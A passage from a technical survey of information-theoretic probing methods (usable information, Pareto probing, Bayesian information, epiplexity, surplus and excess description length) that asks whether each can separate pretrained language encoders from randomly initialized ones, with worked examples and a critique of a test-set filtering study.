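where *H*ᵥ(*T*) is the lowest loss without the vector. If *V* contains every possible function, this is mutual information again. For a restricted *V*, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and so can pretraining.

Usable information can separate a pretrained encoder from a random one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that when a representation encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way, the total information can be high while the usable information is low. This probably happens with a random encoder and a linear probe, at least on tasks that depend on context.

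However, the size of the gap depends on the researcher's choice of *V*. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the encoder represents the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, base it on the network's own architecture. A transformer layer uses attention heads to combine information from different words, so their probe has exactly the structure of an attention head. It could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two related models.

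As Hewitt and colleagues point out, usable information doesn't account for how many examples the probe needed. The probes for the invented encoders A and B both ended at a loss of 0.20 bits, although B's took much longer. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and 0.20 bits is the lowest loss these probes can reach, both encoders have 0.80 bits of usable information. In practice, the measure is close to the final log loss of a chosen type of probe, so it separates encoders only when their final losses differ.

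To remove what a baseline already provides, Hewitt and colleagues give the probe the baseline's vector and the encoder's vector side by side, then subtract the performance of a probe that gets only the baseline's vector. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ELMo's second layer beats its embedding layer by 0.16 bits when each has its own probe, but adds 0.20 bits when the probe gets both. Some information about the word itself is harder to extract from the second layer than from the embedding layer, and ordinary subtraction counts this as a loss. The same method would work with a random encoder as the baseline. The result would be the information that this type of probe can extract from the pretrained layer but not from the random one, an amount that would be zero under true mutual information.

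### Accuracy against complexity

A researcher can vary the complexity of the probes instead of choosing one set. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against their complexity. A probe lies on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, gives each representation a single score.

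For linear probes, they measure complexity by the nuclear norm of the weight matrix, roughly its size. For MLPs, they shuffle the labels and measure how many a probe of the same design can memorize. Neither measure is neutral, and they admit that with a measure based on the weights, anyone can always "hack" the assumptions to favour certain probes.

Their results also show why simplicity can't be the only goal. The simplest probes can use little more than the identity of the word, so they do best on vectors that provide only that. With complexity measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at predicting part of speech at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

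The results differ for full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the head of every word in a sentence. With shuffled labels as the measure, the English hypervolumes are 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. In Marathi, they are 0.25, 0.27 and 0.24. These random vectors are fixed for each word and contain no context, so a randomly initialized encoder might score higher.

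Sutter and colleagues provide evidence from language models with random weights, using a method other than probing. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The researchers trained a map to find a variable in a Pythia model's vectors that records the order of the names. They then swapped this variable between sentences and checked whether the model's answer changed as a simple algorithm predicted. With an eight-layer map, this worked almost perfectly at every stage of the model's training, even before the first step, when the model could not do the task at all. Maps with one or two layers worked perfectly only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

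The trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity can therefore separate a pretrained encoder from a random one, and the difference appears with the simpler probes. The researcher still has to choose a family of probes and a way to measure their complexity.

### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit how much data the observer has seen. Their observer starts with prior beliefs about the probe's weights and updates them on *N* labelled examples, *d*. Bayesian mutual information is

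*I*(*R* → *T* | *d*) = *H*(*T* | *d*) − *H*(*T* | *R*, *d*)

The first term is the observer's log loss when it predicts new tags from the label counts alone, and the second is its loss when it also uses the vectors. With no data, the two predictions are the same, so the difference is zero. With unlimited data, the difference approaches the true mutual information if the observer's probes can represent the true probabilities, and usable information if they can't.

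In the invented example, the loss without vectors is 1 bit. After 100 labels, encoder A provides 0.70 bits of Bayesian information and encoder B provides 0.20. After 800 labels, they provide 0.80 and 0.78. The measure can therefore separate a pretrained encoder from a random one when data are limited. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to this measure, because processing can make information available after fewer examples.

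Bayesian information can also be negative. With few examples, the probes on BERT and related models predicted dependency labels worse than the label counts alone, because their high-dimensional vectors made overfitting easy. The probes on fastText did better than the counts even with few examples. In the part-of-speech experiments, fixed random word vectors gave much less information than fastText at first, but nearly as much in English with more examples. Pimentel and Cotterell expected this, since both kinds of vector identify the word. They didn't test a randomly initialized encoder.

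A plot of Bayesian information against *N* is essentially an upside-down learning curve, so a researcher who wants a single number still has to choose *N*, as well as the probe and the prior. Bayesian information is also closely related to the online code. If Alice and Bob update the probe after every label, the Bayesian information summed over all steps is the number of bits that the vectors save over a code based on label counts.

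Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to codelength and surplus description length because those grow without limit as data are added, while theirs converges to a fixed value. This is an advantage when comparing datasets of different sizes. But if the probes can represent the true probabilities, their measure converges to the true mutual information, which is the same for both encoders.

### Epiplexity

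Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a more general measure for observers with limited computing time. Consider all programs that can assign a probability to the data *X* within a time limit. Let *P*\* be the program that minimizes

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of *P*\* is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that this observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer.

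Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of binary cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. They trained language models to predict the state of a row after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly for a long time, and epiplexity was high. An observer with unlimited time could apply the rule and predict all three perfectly.

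Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simpler method starts with the online code and subtracts the bits that the final model would need for the same data:

epiplexity ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/*Pᵢ*(*Zᵢ*) − log₂ 1/*P*ₘ(*Zᵢ*)]

Here *Pᵢ* is the model just before it trains on example *Zᵢ*, and *P*ₘ is the final model. This is the learning cost from the Alice and Bob example, in the version that can also include memorized labels.

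Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is only a heuristic, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Their more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model. At each step it counts roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the total is the length of an actual code for the student. Requential coding is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the heuristic. The heuristic's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both take too much compute to serve directly as a training signal for each batch.

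Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare datasets, not encoders. But they define a conditional version for tasks such as predicting labels from images, which a researcher could apply to predicting labels from an encoder's vectors. The researcher would define the observer by a time limit and, in practice, also by a type of network and a training procedure.

Epiplexity could separate a pretrained encoder from a random one, but not always in the same direction. If the observer can learn the task from the random encoder, its program has to contain the grammar that a pretrained encoder would have supplied, so the epiplexity should be higher for the random encoder. If the observer can't learn the task, the best program is short and leaves the labels mostly unexplained, so the epiplexity is low and the entropy high. Zhang and colleagues' random versions of RoBERTa resemble the second case,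 because their codelengths generally had the smallest model part, which is essentially the simpler estimate of epiplexity. Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that the labels are easy to predict from the vectors or that the observer failed to learn them, and only the time-bounded entropy distinguishes the two cases.

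## The view that a target loss must be fixed first

Accuracy after *n* labels and codelength for *n* labels both depend on *n*, which is usually the number of labels that happened to be available. With more labels, a different encoder might do better. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose fixing a target loss instead of the amount of data. A researcher first decides how low the probe's loss must be for the task to count as solved, then measures how much data the probe needs to reach that loss.

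They think the best representation is the one from which a probe can learn the task most efficiently, because labels are expensive. They also object that the existing measures always produce a ranking, even when no probe is good yet and a ranking would be premature. Mutual information avoids the dependence on *n* by assuming unlimited data, but then no representation can score higher than the raw data.

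### One curve, five measures

Whitney and colleagues relate all the measures to a single learning curve. Its height, *L*(*n*), is the probe's loss on new examples after training on *n* labels, averaged over many possible training sets of that size so that the result doesn't depend on one sample.

| Measure | Where it is on the plot | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or accuracy after *n* labels | Vertical slice: the height of the curve at *n* | *n* |
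| Mutual information | The height that the curve of an ideal probe approaches with unlimited labels (lower means more information) | Neither |
| Codelength | Area under the curve from 0 to *n* | *n* |
| ε sample complexity | Horizontal slice: the number of labels at which the curve comes down to ε | ε |
| Surplus description length | Area under the curve but above a horizontal line at ε | ε |

Every measure in the table also depends on the probe and how it is trained, except mutual information, which assumes a perfect one.

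### The parity example

An invented task shows how much the choice of *n* can matter. Each example is a string of *d* random bits, and the label is 1 if a fixed hidden subset of positions contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α.

Suppose *d* is 100 and α is 0.1. With the noisy copy, the best a probe can do is repeat the bit it receives. It is right 90% of the time from the first example and never improves. Even if its predicted probabilities match the noise rate, its loss stays at 0.47 bits per label.

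With the raw string, each labelled example gives the probe one equation about the hidden list. A new label follows from the earlier ones only if the new string is a combination of the earlier strings, so the probe can predict almost nothing until it has nearly 100 independent equations. Once it has all 100, it can solve for the hidden list by Gaussian elimination and predict every later label correctly. The chance that it still lacks 100 independent equations shrinks exponentially as *n* grows beyond 100.

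The noisy copy therefore has the better loss and accuracy below about 100 examples, and the raw string does above that. The ranking by codelength switches later. Encoding the labels with the raw string takes 1 bit for each independent equation, 100 bits in all, and nothing afterwards. The noisy copy takes 0.47 bits for every label, so its total passes 100 bits only at the 214th label. Between those two points, the raw string is more accurate but the noisy copy still has the shorter codelength.

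The raw string is a bit like a random encoder, since it keeps all the information but the probe has to learn to extract it. The noisy copy is more like a pretrained encoder that makes a property easy to read but has lost some of the information about it.

### The two measures

With a chosen loss level ε, the definitions are

ε sample complexity = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε), summed over *i* = 1, 2, 3, …

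The surplus counts only the part of each loss that lies above ε. The sum has infinitely many terms but is finite if the loss eventually drops to ε and stays there. Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus with the irreducible loss in place of ε, but nobody can compute that loss on real data. If ε is below the irreducible loss, no probe can reach the target and both measures are infinite for every encoder.

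If we cut the surplus area into thin horizontal strips, the length of each strip is the number of labels the probe needs to reach that level of loss. The surplus therefore adds up the sample complexities for ε and every easier target above it. This makes it less sensitive than sample complexity to where the curve crosses a single loss level.

For the invented encoders A and B, take ε = 0.25 bits. With either encoder, each of the first 100 labels takes 1 bit to encode, 0.75 bits above the target, so these labels add 75 bits to the surplus. Encoder A's next block has a loss of 0.30 and adds 5 bits, bringing its surplus to 80. Encoder B's next three blocks add 55, 60 and 40 bits, bringing its surplus to 230. B's surplus is 2.9 times A's, while its total codelength is only 1.4 times A's (606 bits against 428). The ε sample complexity is 200 labels for A and 800 for B, although 800 is only the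 first size tested at which B's loss is below the target.

Adding thousands more labels would change none of these figures, because both probes have already passed the target.

### Reversals on real data

Whitney and colleagues first tested the measures on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained probes with two hidden layers on three representations: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained to recognize objects in CIFAR-10, and the output of an autoencoder that had learned to compress each digit into eight numbers. The target loss was 0.1 nats per label (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and all losses and codelengths below are in nats.

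| | CIFAR network | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Codelength, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss after 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Codelength, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Surplus, 31,936 labels available | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| ε sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The autoencoder is best by both loss and codelength with 60 labels, and the CIFAR network is clearly best by both with 31,936. At 60 labels, the target-based measures don't rank the representations and show only that each needs more than 60 labels to reach the target, which seems right when the lowest loss is seven times the target.

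Pixels and the autoencoder show the same disagreement as the parity example. Pixels have the lower loss when all the labels are used, but the autoencoder still has the shorter code because it learned faster at the start.

The autoencoder's surplus of 1,705 is only a minimum, so the actual value could be higher than the 1,837 for pixels. If the autoencoder's loss never falls to 0.1, its surplus is infinite. For an encoder that hasn't reached the target loss, the minimum is the codelength minus *n* times ε, so comparing two such minimums gives the same ranking as comparing codelengths.

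The second experiment used part-of-speech tagging on the three layers of the trained ELMo, with Voita and Titov's code and the same target of 0.1.

| | Layer 0 (embeddings) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after 461 labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss after 474,838 labels | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
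| Surplus, 474,838 labels available | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| ε sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

The embedding layer has the shortest code at 461 labels and the longest at 474,838. At the larger size, layer 2's codelength is 1.24 times layer 1's, but its surplus is 2.6 times as large. As with A and B, the surplus leaves out most of the cost that the two layers share, so the difference in learning is easier to see. (Layer 0 never reaches the target, so its minimum should be the codelength minus 47,484, or about 44,900. The published 40,883 is lower, which suggests that the surpluses and codelengths come from slightly different sums. It is safer to compare surpluses with each other.)

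The comparison of layers 1 and 2 depends on a narrow margin, because layer 2's loss of 0.09, an average over four runs, is only just below the target. With a target of 0.085, layer 1 would still have passed, but layer 2 would have had only a lower bound. Whitney and colleagues also give an algorithm with a statistical guarantee, which treats an estimate as final only once the loss has fallen to half of ε. By that stricter rule, both layers' figures would be lower bounds.

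Neither experiment includes a random encoder. The closest substitute is the raw pixels, an untrained representation that contains everything needed for the task. The CIFAR network reached the target with about a ninth as many labels as the pixels needed, even though it had learned from photographs of animals and vehicles rather than digits. But a random network would mix the pixels together, and the probe might do better or worse with the mixture than with the pixels themselves.

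### Excess description length

To compute a surplus, a researcher has to choose ε and have enough data to reach it. Donoway and colleagues avoid both requirements by replacing ε with the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

excess description length = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* · *L*(test)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example *i* just before the model learns from it, so the sum is the online codelength. The researcher needs only the losses from the first pass through the training data and one test result. The excess is the part of the codelength due to learning, which is 108 bits for encoder A and 286 bits for encoder B.

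Donoway and colleagues compare this excess with a surplus measured from *L*\*, the lowest loss that the type of model can reach. The excess is smaller than that surplus by *n* · (*L*(test) − *L*\*). The two are equal if the final model reaches *L*\*, but can differ greatly if its loss is far above it.

This difference matters a great deal for random encoders. Suppose the probe for a third encoder, C, gets stuck at a loss of 0.90 bits after the first 100 labels. Encoding all 1,600 labels takes 1,450 bits, and the final probe would need 1,440 for the same number of fresh ones. The excess is only 10 bits, far below A's 108, although C is by far the worst of the three. A researcher who took a low excess as a sign of easy extraction would rank C first. With a target of 0.25 bits, C's surplus is at least 1,050 bits and still rising. The same problem arose with Zhang and colleagues' random versions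 of RoBERTa, which had the smallest model part of the codelength. I think this is the best argument for fixing the target in advance, because an encoder then can't score well just because its probe stopped improving early.

When the labels have no pattern, the excess should be close to zero for any encoder. Suppose each label is an independent random draw from *K* possibilities. The probe has to predict each training label before learning from it, so it can't do better than log₂ *K* bits per label. Even if it later memorizes the training labels, that doesn't help it predict the test labels, so the test loss is also about log₂ *K* and the two terms cancel. Donoway and colleagues suggest this as a check on real measurements, since a clearly positive excess means there was something to learn.

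The random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task are a different case. Each word keeps its tag in the test text, so memorizing the tags lowers the test loss and the excess is positive. Donoway and colleagues have a simple model that fits this situation well, though they don't apply it to control tasks. A task consists of *K* separate facts, all equally common, and the model learns each one from a single example, which lowers the loss on that fact by Δ bits. After *n* examples, the expected excess is

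*K*Δ · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

With 10,000 word types and tags drawn evenly from 45, Δ is 5.49 bits. The excess would be about 14,500 bits after 10,000 labels and would level off at about 55,000 bits. Real words are not equally common, and a probe usually needs more than one example of each, so real learning would be slower. But the model shows that a positive excess on a random encoder could come entirely from memorized words.

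The excess also depends on how the researcher trains the model. If two training runs end at the same test loss, but one uses a tenth of the other's learning rate, the slower run makes worse predictions along the way and has a larger excess. Donoway and colleagues recommend keeping the training procedure fixed in comparisons. But a learning rate that suits one encoder's vectors may be too low for another's if the vectors differ in scale. Whitney and colleagues, whose measures also depend on the training procedure, rescaled all their MNIST representations to the same mean and variance for this reason.

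### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed the excess to study whether fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on a particular task, elicits an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. If a model already has eight candidate rules for a task, one example that fits only one of them can be enough, whereas a model with none of the necessary knowledge needs many examples. They expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if the model already has the ability, and to rise at first if the model has to learn it. In the model of separate facts, the excess per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per fact.

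This resembles the difference between a pretrained encoder, which already groups similar words, and a random one, where the probe has to learn the grouping. The excess per label might therefore fall from the start with the pretrained encoder but rise at first with the random one. Nobody seems to have tested this on frozen encoders.

Donoway and colleagues also preview a companion study on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models. In one experiment, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* (2026), which appears to be this companion study, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to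 elicit it.

Neither the preview nor the abstract of *Bits That Count* mentions a randomly initialized model. The closest comparison is the multiplication experiment, which compares models with and without relevant earlier training. It supports the idea that such training reduces the information needed later, but both models had already learned from a lot of other text.

### Choosing the target

Whitney and colleagues' ranking depends on the target loss ε instead of the dataset size *n*, and the choice of ε can be just as decisive. In the parity example, with a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy ranks first because it meets the target at once, while the raw string needs about 100 examples. With a target of 0.25 bits, the raw string ranks first because it still needs about 100 examples, while the noisy copy never reaches the target.

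Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results show the same thing for a trained and a random encoder. Their best autoencoder reaches 80% accuracy with fewer labels than the random LSTM, but only the random LSTM reaches 93.5% with the full dataset.

Whitney and colleagues suggest two ways to choose ε. For a practical system, ε should be part of the specification, for example 80% accuracy for a program that detects objects in video. For research, they suggest training a large model on the raw data with all the labels and using its validation loss as the target. They want researchers to agree on benchmarks that specify the task, the target and the probe. The second method makes some sense for random encoders, because the target is the loss a model can reach by learning from the labels without pretraining. But a small probe on a random encoder may still not reach the loss of a large model trained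 on the raw text.

The choice of target matters less when one learning curve is below the other everywhere. The encoder with the lower curve then does at least as well for every *n* and every ε, and the choice of either affects only the size of its lead. Encoder B's surplus is never smaller than A's. It is 2.6 times A's at a target of 0.20 bits, 2.9 times at 0.25 and 1.8 times at 0.50, and the two are equal at 0.80. Zhang and Bowman's language model likewise beat the random LSTM at every data size they tested.

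A random encoder may never reach a demanding target, in which case the researcher can report only a lower bound. For sample complexity, that bound can still be useful. Neither of Zhang and Bowman's random LSTMs reaches 94% on part-of-speech tagging, so at that target the saving in labels is at least a hundredfold. It remains unknown whether the random LSTM would reach 94% with twice as many labels as there are, with a thousand times as many, or never.

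The problem is more serious with current language models and harder tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, also fix the performance first, but count the bits in a program instead of labels. Their task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to a model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed examples for fine-tuning, or a set of new weights, so it can change the model as well as read from it. (*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, takes a related approach and counts how many parameters have to be trained to recover a given share of the gap in performance.)

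Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared randomly initialized and pretrained versions of Olmo3 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, their best score was 1.1% with the random version and 67.6% with the pretrained one. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The pretrained model reached its best maths score with a program of about 5 million bits. There is no corresponding figure for the random model because it never came close to that score.

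However, two inequalities that Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove imply that the random model must also have a finite figure. A program for it could contain all the pretrained model's weights, which take about 110 billion bits at 16 bits each, and then proceed as before. The random model's failure therefore reflects the methods they tried, all of which learned only from task data. A small probe on a frozen encoder cannot contain the pretrained weights in this way, because it has no room for a second encoder.

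Vergara-Browne and colleagues, including Titov and Pimentel, see no principled way to choose one combination of program length and score, so they publish the whole trade-off curve. Researchers who compare probes can do the same by reporting how many labels each encoder needs for every target loss, which can be read off the learning curve by starting from the loss on the vertical axis. This requires no additional probes, and Whitney and colleagues' software can compute a learning curve in about two minutes on a single GPU.

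## The view that the test data are at fault

Zhang and Bowman reduced the number of labels, and Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with codelength. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) that accuracy may be good enough and that the test data are at fault. In their view, pretrained and random encoders get similar scores largely because the usual test sets repeat much of the training data. They report that even a linear probe separates the encoders once the repeated items are removed.

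### The experiment

Ray Choudhury and Kalra used 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks to compare BERT and RoBERTa with copies in which every weight was random, including the word embeddings. For each marked span, they averaged the top-layer vectors of its words, and for tasks with two spans they averaged the two span vectors. The probe was either linear or an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units.

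The main filter removes a test item if it also occurs in the training data and always has the same label there. If "Google" is an organization every time it appears in training, a probe can label it from memory, whatever the encoder. The probes still train on the full training set.

Filtering removes 97% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank but only 3% of the items in SemEval, the relations dataset, where the same pair of phrases rarely appears twice. The table gives accuracies (%) for the linear probe on BERT and its random copy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra published the filtered accuracies and the percentage that each encoder lost through filtering. The accuracies on the full test sets can be calculated from those two figures.

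| Dataset | Share removed | BERT, full test | Random copy, full test | BERT, filtered | Random copy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 70.5 | 92.9 | 50.7 | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Dependency labels (Penn Treebank) | 62.2 | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Constituents (OntoNotes) | 45.0 | 71.7 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
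| Relations (SemEval) | 3.4 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 55.1 | 22.4 |
| Dependency arcs (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| Definite pronouns | 29.0 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

With the larger probe, BERT's accuracy on the filtered part-of-speech data is 84.3%, and the random copy's is 48.8%. The results for RoBERTa are similar. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lose a larger share of their accuracy than the pretrained encoders do, and on eight of those the loss is more than twice as large.

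The last two rows of the table are exceptions. In the arc task, the probe decides whether two words have a direct grammatical link, and in the pronoun task, whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase. The linear probe barely separates the encoders on either task, probably in part because it can't test whether two words are related. It is applied to the average of two vectors, so it only adds up a score for each word. The larger probe can test for a relation, and on filtered arcs it scores 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with the random copy.

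On pronouns, the larger probe reaches 59.9% with BERT but only 51.6% with RoBERTa, and about 50% with each random copy. The random copy's 1.3-point lead under the linear probe is probably due to chance, since it amounts to about nine of the roughly 670 items left after filtering.

### What the filter leaves in the test

The figure of 97% doesn't fit the definition of the filter. In the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank, only 45% of the running words belong to a type that always has the same tag, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The other 55% are occurrences of ambiguous words such as "back", which has six tags in the book's examples. A filter that removed only words with a single label should therefore remove roughly half of the test words, or somewhat more, since a rare second tag may be missing from the training portion. The 97% looks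 much more like the share of test words that occur in the training data at all.

If so, the filter also removes the words that best test whether an encoder uses context. To tag "back" correctly, the probe needs information about the rest of the sentence, so a lookup table will often get it wrong. The filtered test has only about 1,640 of the original 56,684 words, and the probe would have seen almost none of them in training. The test would then mainly measure how well a probe can guess the tag of a new word.

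Filtering can also change the mix of labels. On coreference, filtering raised the linear probe's accuracy by 3% with BERT and 7% with the random copy. Most pairs in the full test set have the answer "no", and filtering presumably made that share even larger. Ray Choudhury and Kalra therefore used a test set with equal numbers of both answers for this task. On that set, the linear probe scored 70.5% with BERT and 60.4% with the random copy.

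### The gap before filtering

The two encoders score far apart even on the full test sets, so repeated items are not hiding the difference between them. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, before any filtering, the random copy is 31 points behind BERT with the linear probe and 14 points behind with the larger probe (82.9% against 97.1%). On relations, where the filter does almost nothing, the linear probe's gap is about 33 points with or without it. On constituents, filtering even narrows the gap slightly, from 25.5 points to 24.0.

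The same figures also give the accuracy on the items that the filter removed. With the larger probe, BERT gets about 97.5% of those part-of-speech items right, and the random copy gets about 83.9%. These items were supposed to conceal the difference between the encoders, but because they make up 97% of the test, they account for 13.2 of the 14.2 points.

The random copy's 82.9% accuracy is low even for memorization. Always choosing a word's most frequent tag gives about 92%, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The random copy's probe may rely on word identity, as Ray Choudhury and Kalra suggest, but it evidently recovered that identity poorly from the top of a random BERT.

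The close scores that started the debate came from other encoders, such as Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM and Voita and Titov's random ELMo, which kept its trained embeddings. Ray Choudhury and Kalra compare their filtered results with Voita and Titov's unfiltered ones, so both the encoder and the test data differ.

Both studies used the OntoNotes data, so comparing them roughly separates the effect of filtering the test data from the effect of changing the encoder, although the probes differ too. The gap between pretrained and random is 2.1 points for ELMo, 17.4 for BERT on the full test and 55.0 for BERT on the filtered test. On relations, the gap is 6.1 points for ELMo and about 39 for BERT both before and after filtering. A good part of what looks like the effect of filtering therefore comes from using a fully random transformer. A proper test of the explanation would filter the test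 data for the random LSTM or the random ELMo, which Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not do.

### Does the filter reveal a difference or select for it?

Removing every test example that a lookup table can solve is bound to lower the score of an encoder with random embeddings. If the probe's training data include "running" but not "jogging", a fully random encoder gives the probe hardly any basis for treating the two words alike.

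With the random copy, the larger probe still gets nearly half of the filtered words right, probably because it has a few clues. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so a new word may share its ending with familiar ones. Random layers also pass on traces of the neighbouring words, and some tags are much more common than others among rare words.

The filter therefore selects, to a considerable extent, for the difference between pretrained and random encoders. A method will always look bad on a test made up of items it cannot solve, and a probe on random embeddings is close to a lookup table. Keeping only the items that a lookup table gets right would be no less arbitrary, and it would presumably shrink the gap.

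But the difference is real, because pretraining did teach BERT which words behave alike, and that knowledge is most useful for new words. The filtered test is good evidence that BERT has this knowledge and a fully random copy lacks it, but it is a poor measure of how much pretraining contributes overall, because the 58.5-point gap (83.3% against 24.8%) was measured on about 3% of the running words.

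We also can't tell from the experiment whether the knowledge is in the embeddings or in the layers above them. An encoder with trained embeddings and random layers above them would also place "jogging" near "running", and might do well on the filtered part-of-speech test without having learned anything about sentences. This baseline would be easy to add. Given Zhang and Bowman's results for embedding layers, I expect it would close much of the gap for part of speech and less of it for dependency labels.

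### The argument against codelength

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also object to codelength on theoretical grounds. Their objection rests on the classical approximation, in which describing a probe with *p* weights trained on *n* labels takes about (*p*/2) log₂ *n* + *C* bits, where *C* doesn't grow with *n*. The rest of the codelength is the fit term, the trained probe's total loss on the labels.

They accept that the approximation fails for deep networks, but they think probes are simple enough for it to hold. Both encoders get the same type of probe and the same labels, so *p* and *n* are the same. They conclude that with enough labels, the codelength doesn't depend on which encoder supplied the vectors, and they question whether codelength is inherently better for comparing encoders.

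The conclusion doesn't follow, because it leaves out the fit term. If both models take the same number of bits to encode, the total codelengths still differ by *n* times the difference in loss per label. With the 950,028 training labels of the Penn Treebank, a difference of 0.1 bits per label adds up to about 95,000 bits.

More data worsens this problem for the argument, because only the fit term grows in proportion to *n*. With a fixed probe and a large enough dataset, the fit term, which is the part that can differ between encoders, therefore makes up almost the whole codelength.

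If the approximation held, codelength would rank the encoders in the same order as the probe's final loss. That would make codelength redundant, which is a reasonable complaint and agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that codelength for RoBERTa mostly followed the final loss. But codelength would still separate the encoders whenever the loss did.

### Is the model cost really equal?

The premise of equal cost is also doubtful. Grünwald warns in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004) that the approximation is generally valid only when *p* is much smaller than *n*. A linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors has 34,605 weights for the Penn Treebank's 45 tags, or one for every 27 labels. For the 19 relations in SemEval, it has 14,611 weights and at most 8,000 training examples, so the condition clearly fails.

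*Theory as data compression* (2026) adds the condition that the best-fitting weights must stay away from the boundary of the allowed range. A linear probe with more weights than examples can often fit every training label. In that case, its loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the best fit lies at infinity.

The approximation also may not apply to probes with a hidden layer. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Grünwald and Roos state it only for "regular" model classes, in which, roughly speaking, different weights must give different predictions. An MLP isn't regular, since swapping two of its hidden units, along with their weights, doesn't change its output.

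The predicted code length for the probe is another reason to doubt the approximation. The smallest probe that Voita and Titov used for part of speech had one hidden layer of 50 units and about 53,000 weights, so the term (*p*/2) log₂ *n* comes to about 530,000 bits. But their online codes for the real tags at ELMo's embedding layer, which cover the labels as well as the probe, took at most 173,000 bits with any of their probes. For the approximation to hold, *C* must be a large negative number. Part of *C* reflects how strongly the probe's predictions respond to changes in its weights, which depends on the vectors, so we can't assume that *C* is the same for two encoders.

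Voita and Titov's control experiment is direct evidence that the model's share of the codelength can differ even when *p* and *n* are the same. That share was several times larger for the random tags than for the real ones, under both the variational and the online code.

That experiment compares two sets of labels using an MLP with two hidden layers. It doesn't show how much the codelength would differ between a pretrained and a random encoder under a linear probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not compute any codelengths, so their paper doesn't show this either.

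They suggest that codelength may be unnecessary for some edge-probing datasets, particularly the large ones, but explicitly say that they are not criticizing information-theoretic probing in general. They also warn against extending their results to datasets they didn't study, and offer no automatic way to remove such biases from a new dataset.

### Words the probe has never seen

Filtering the test data and shrinking the training data both raise the share of test words that the probe hasn't seen. This is probably also why random embeddings fell so far behind trained ones when Zhang and Bowman cut the labels to 1%.

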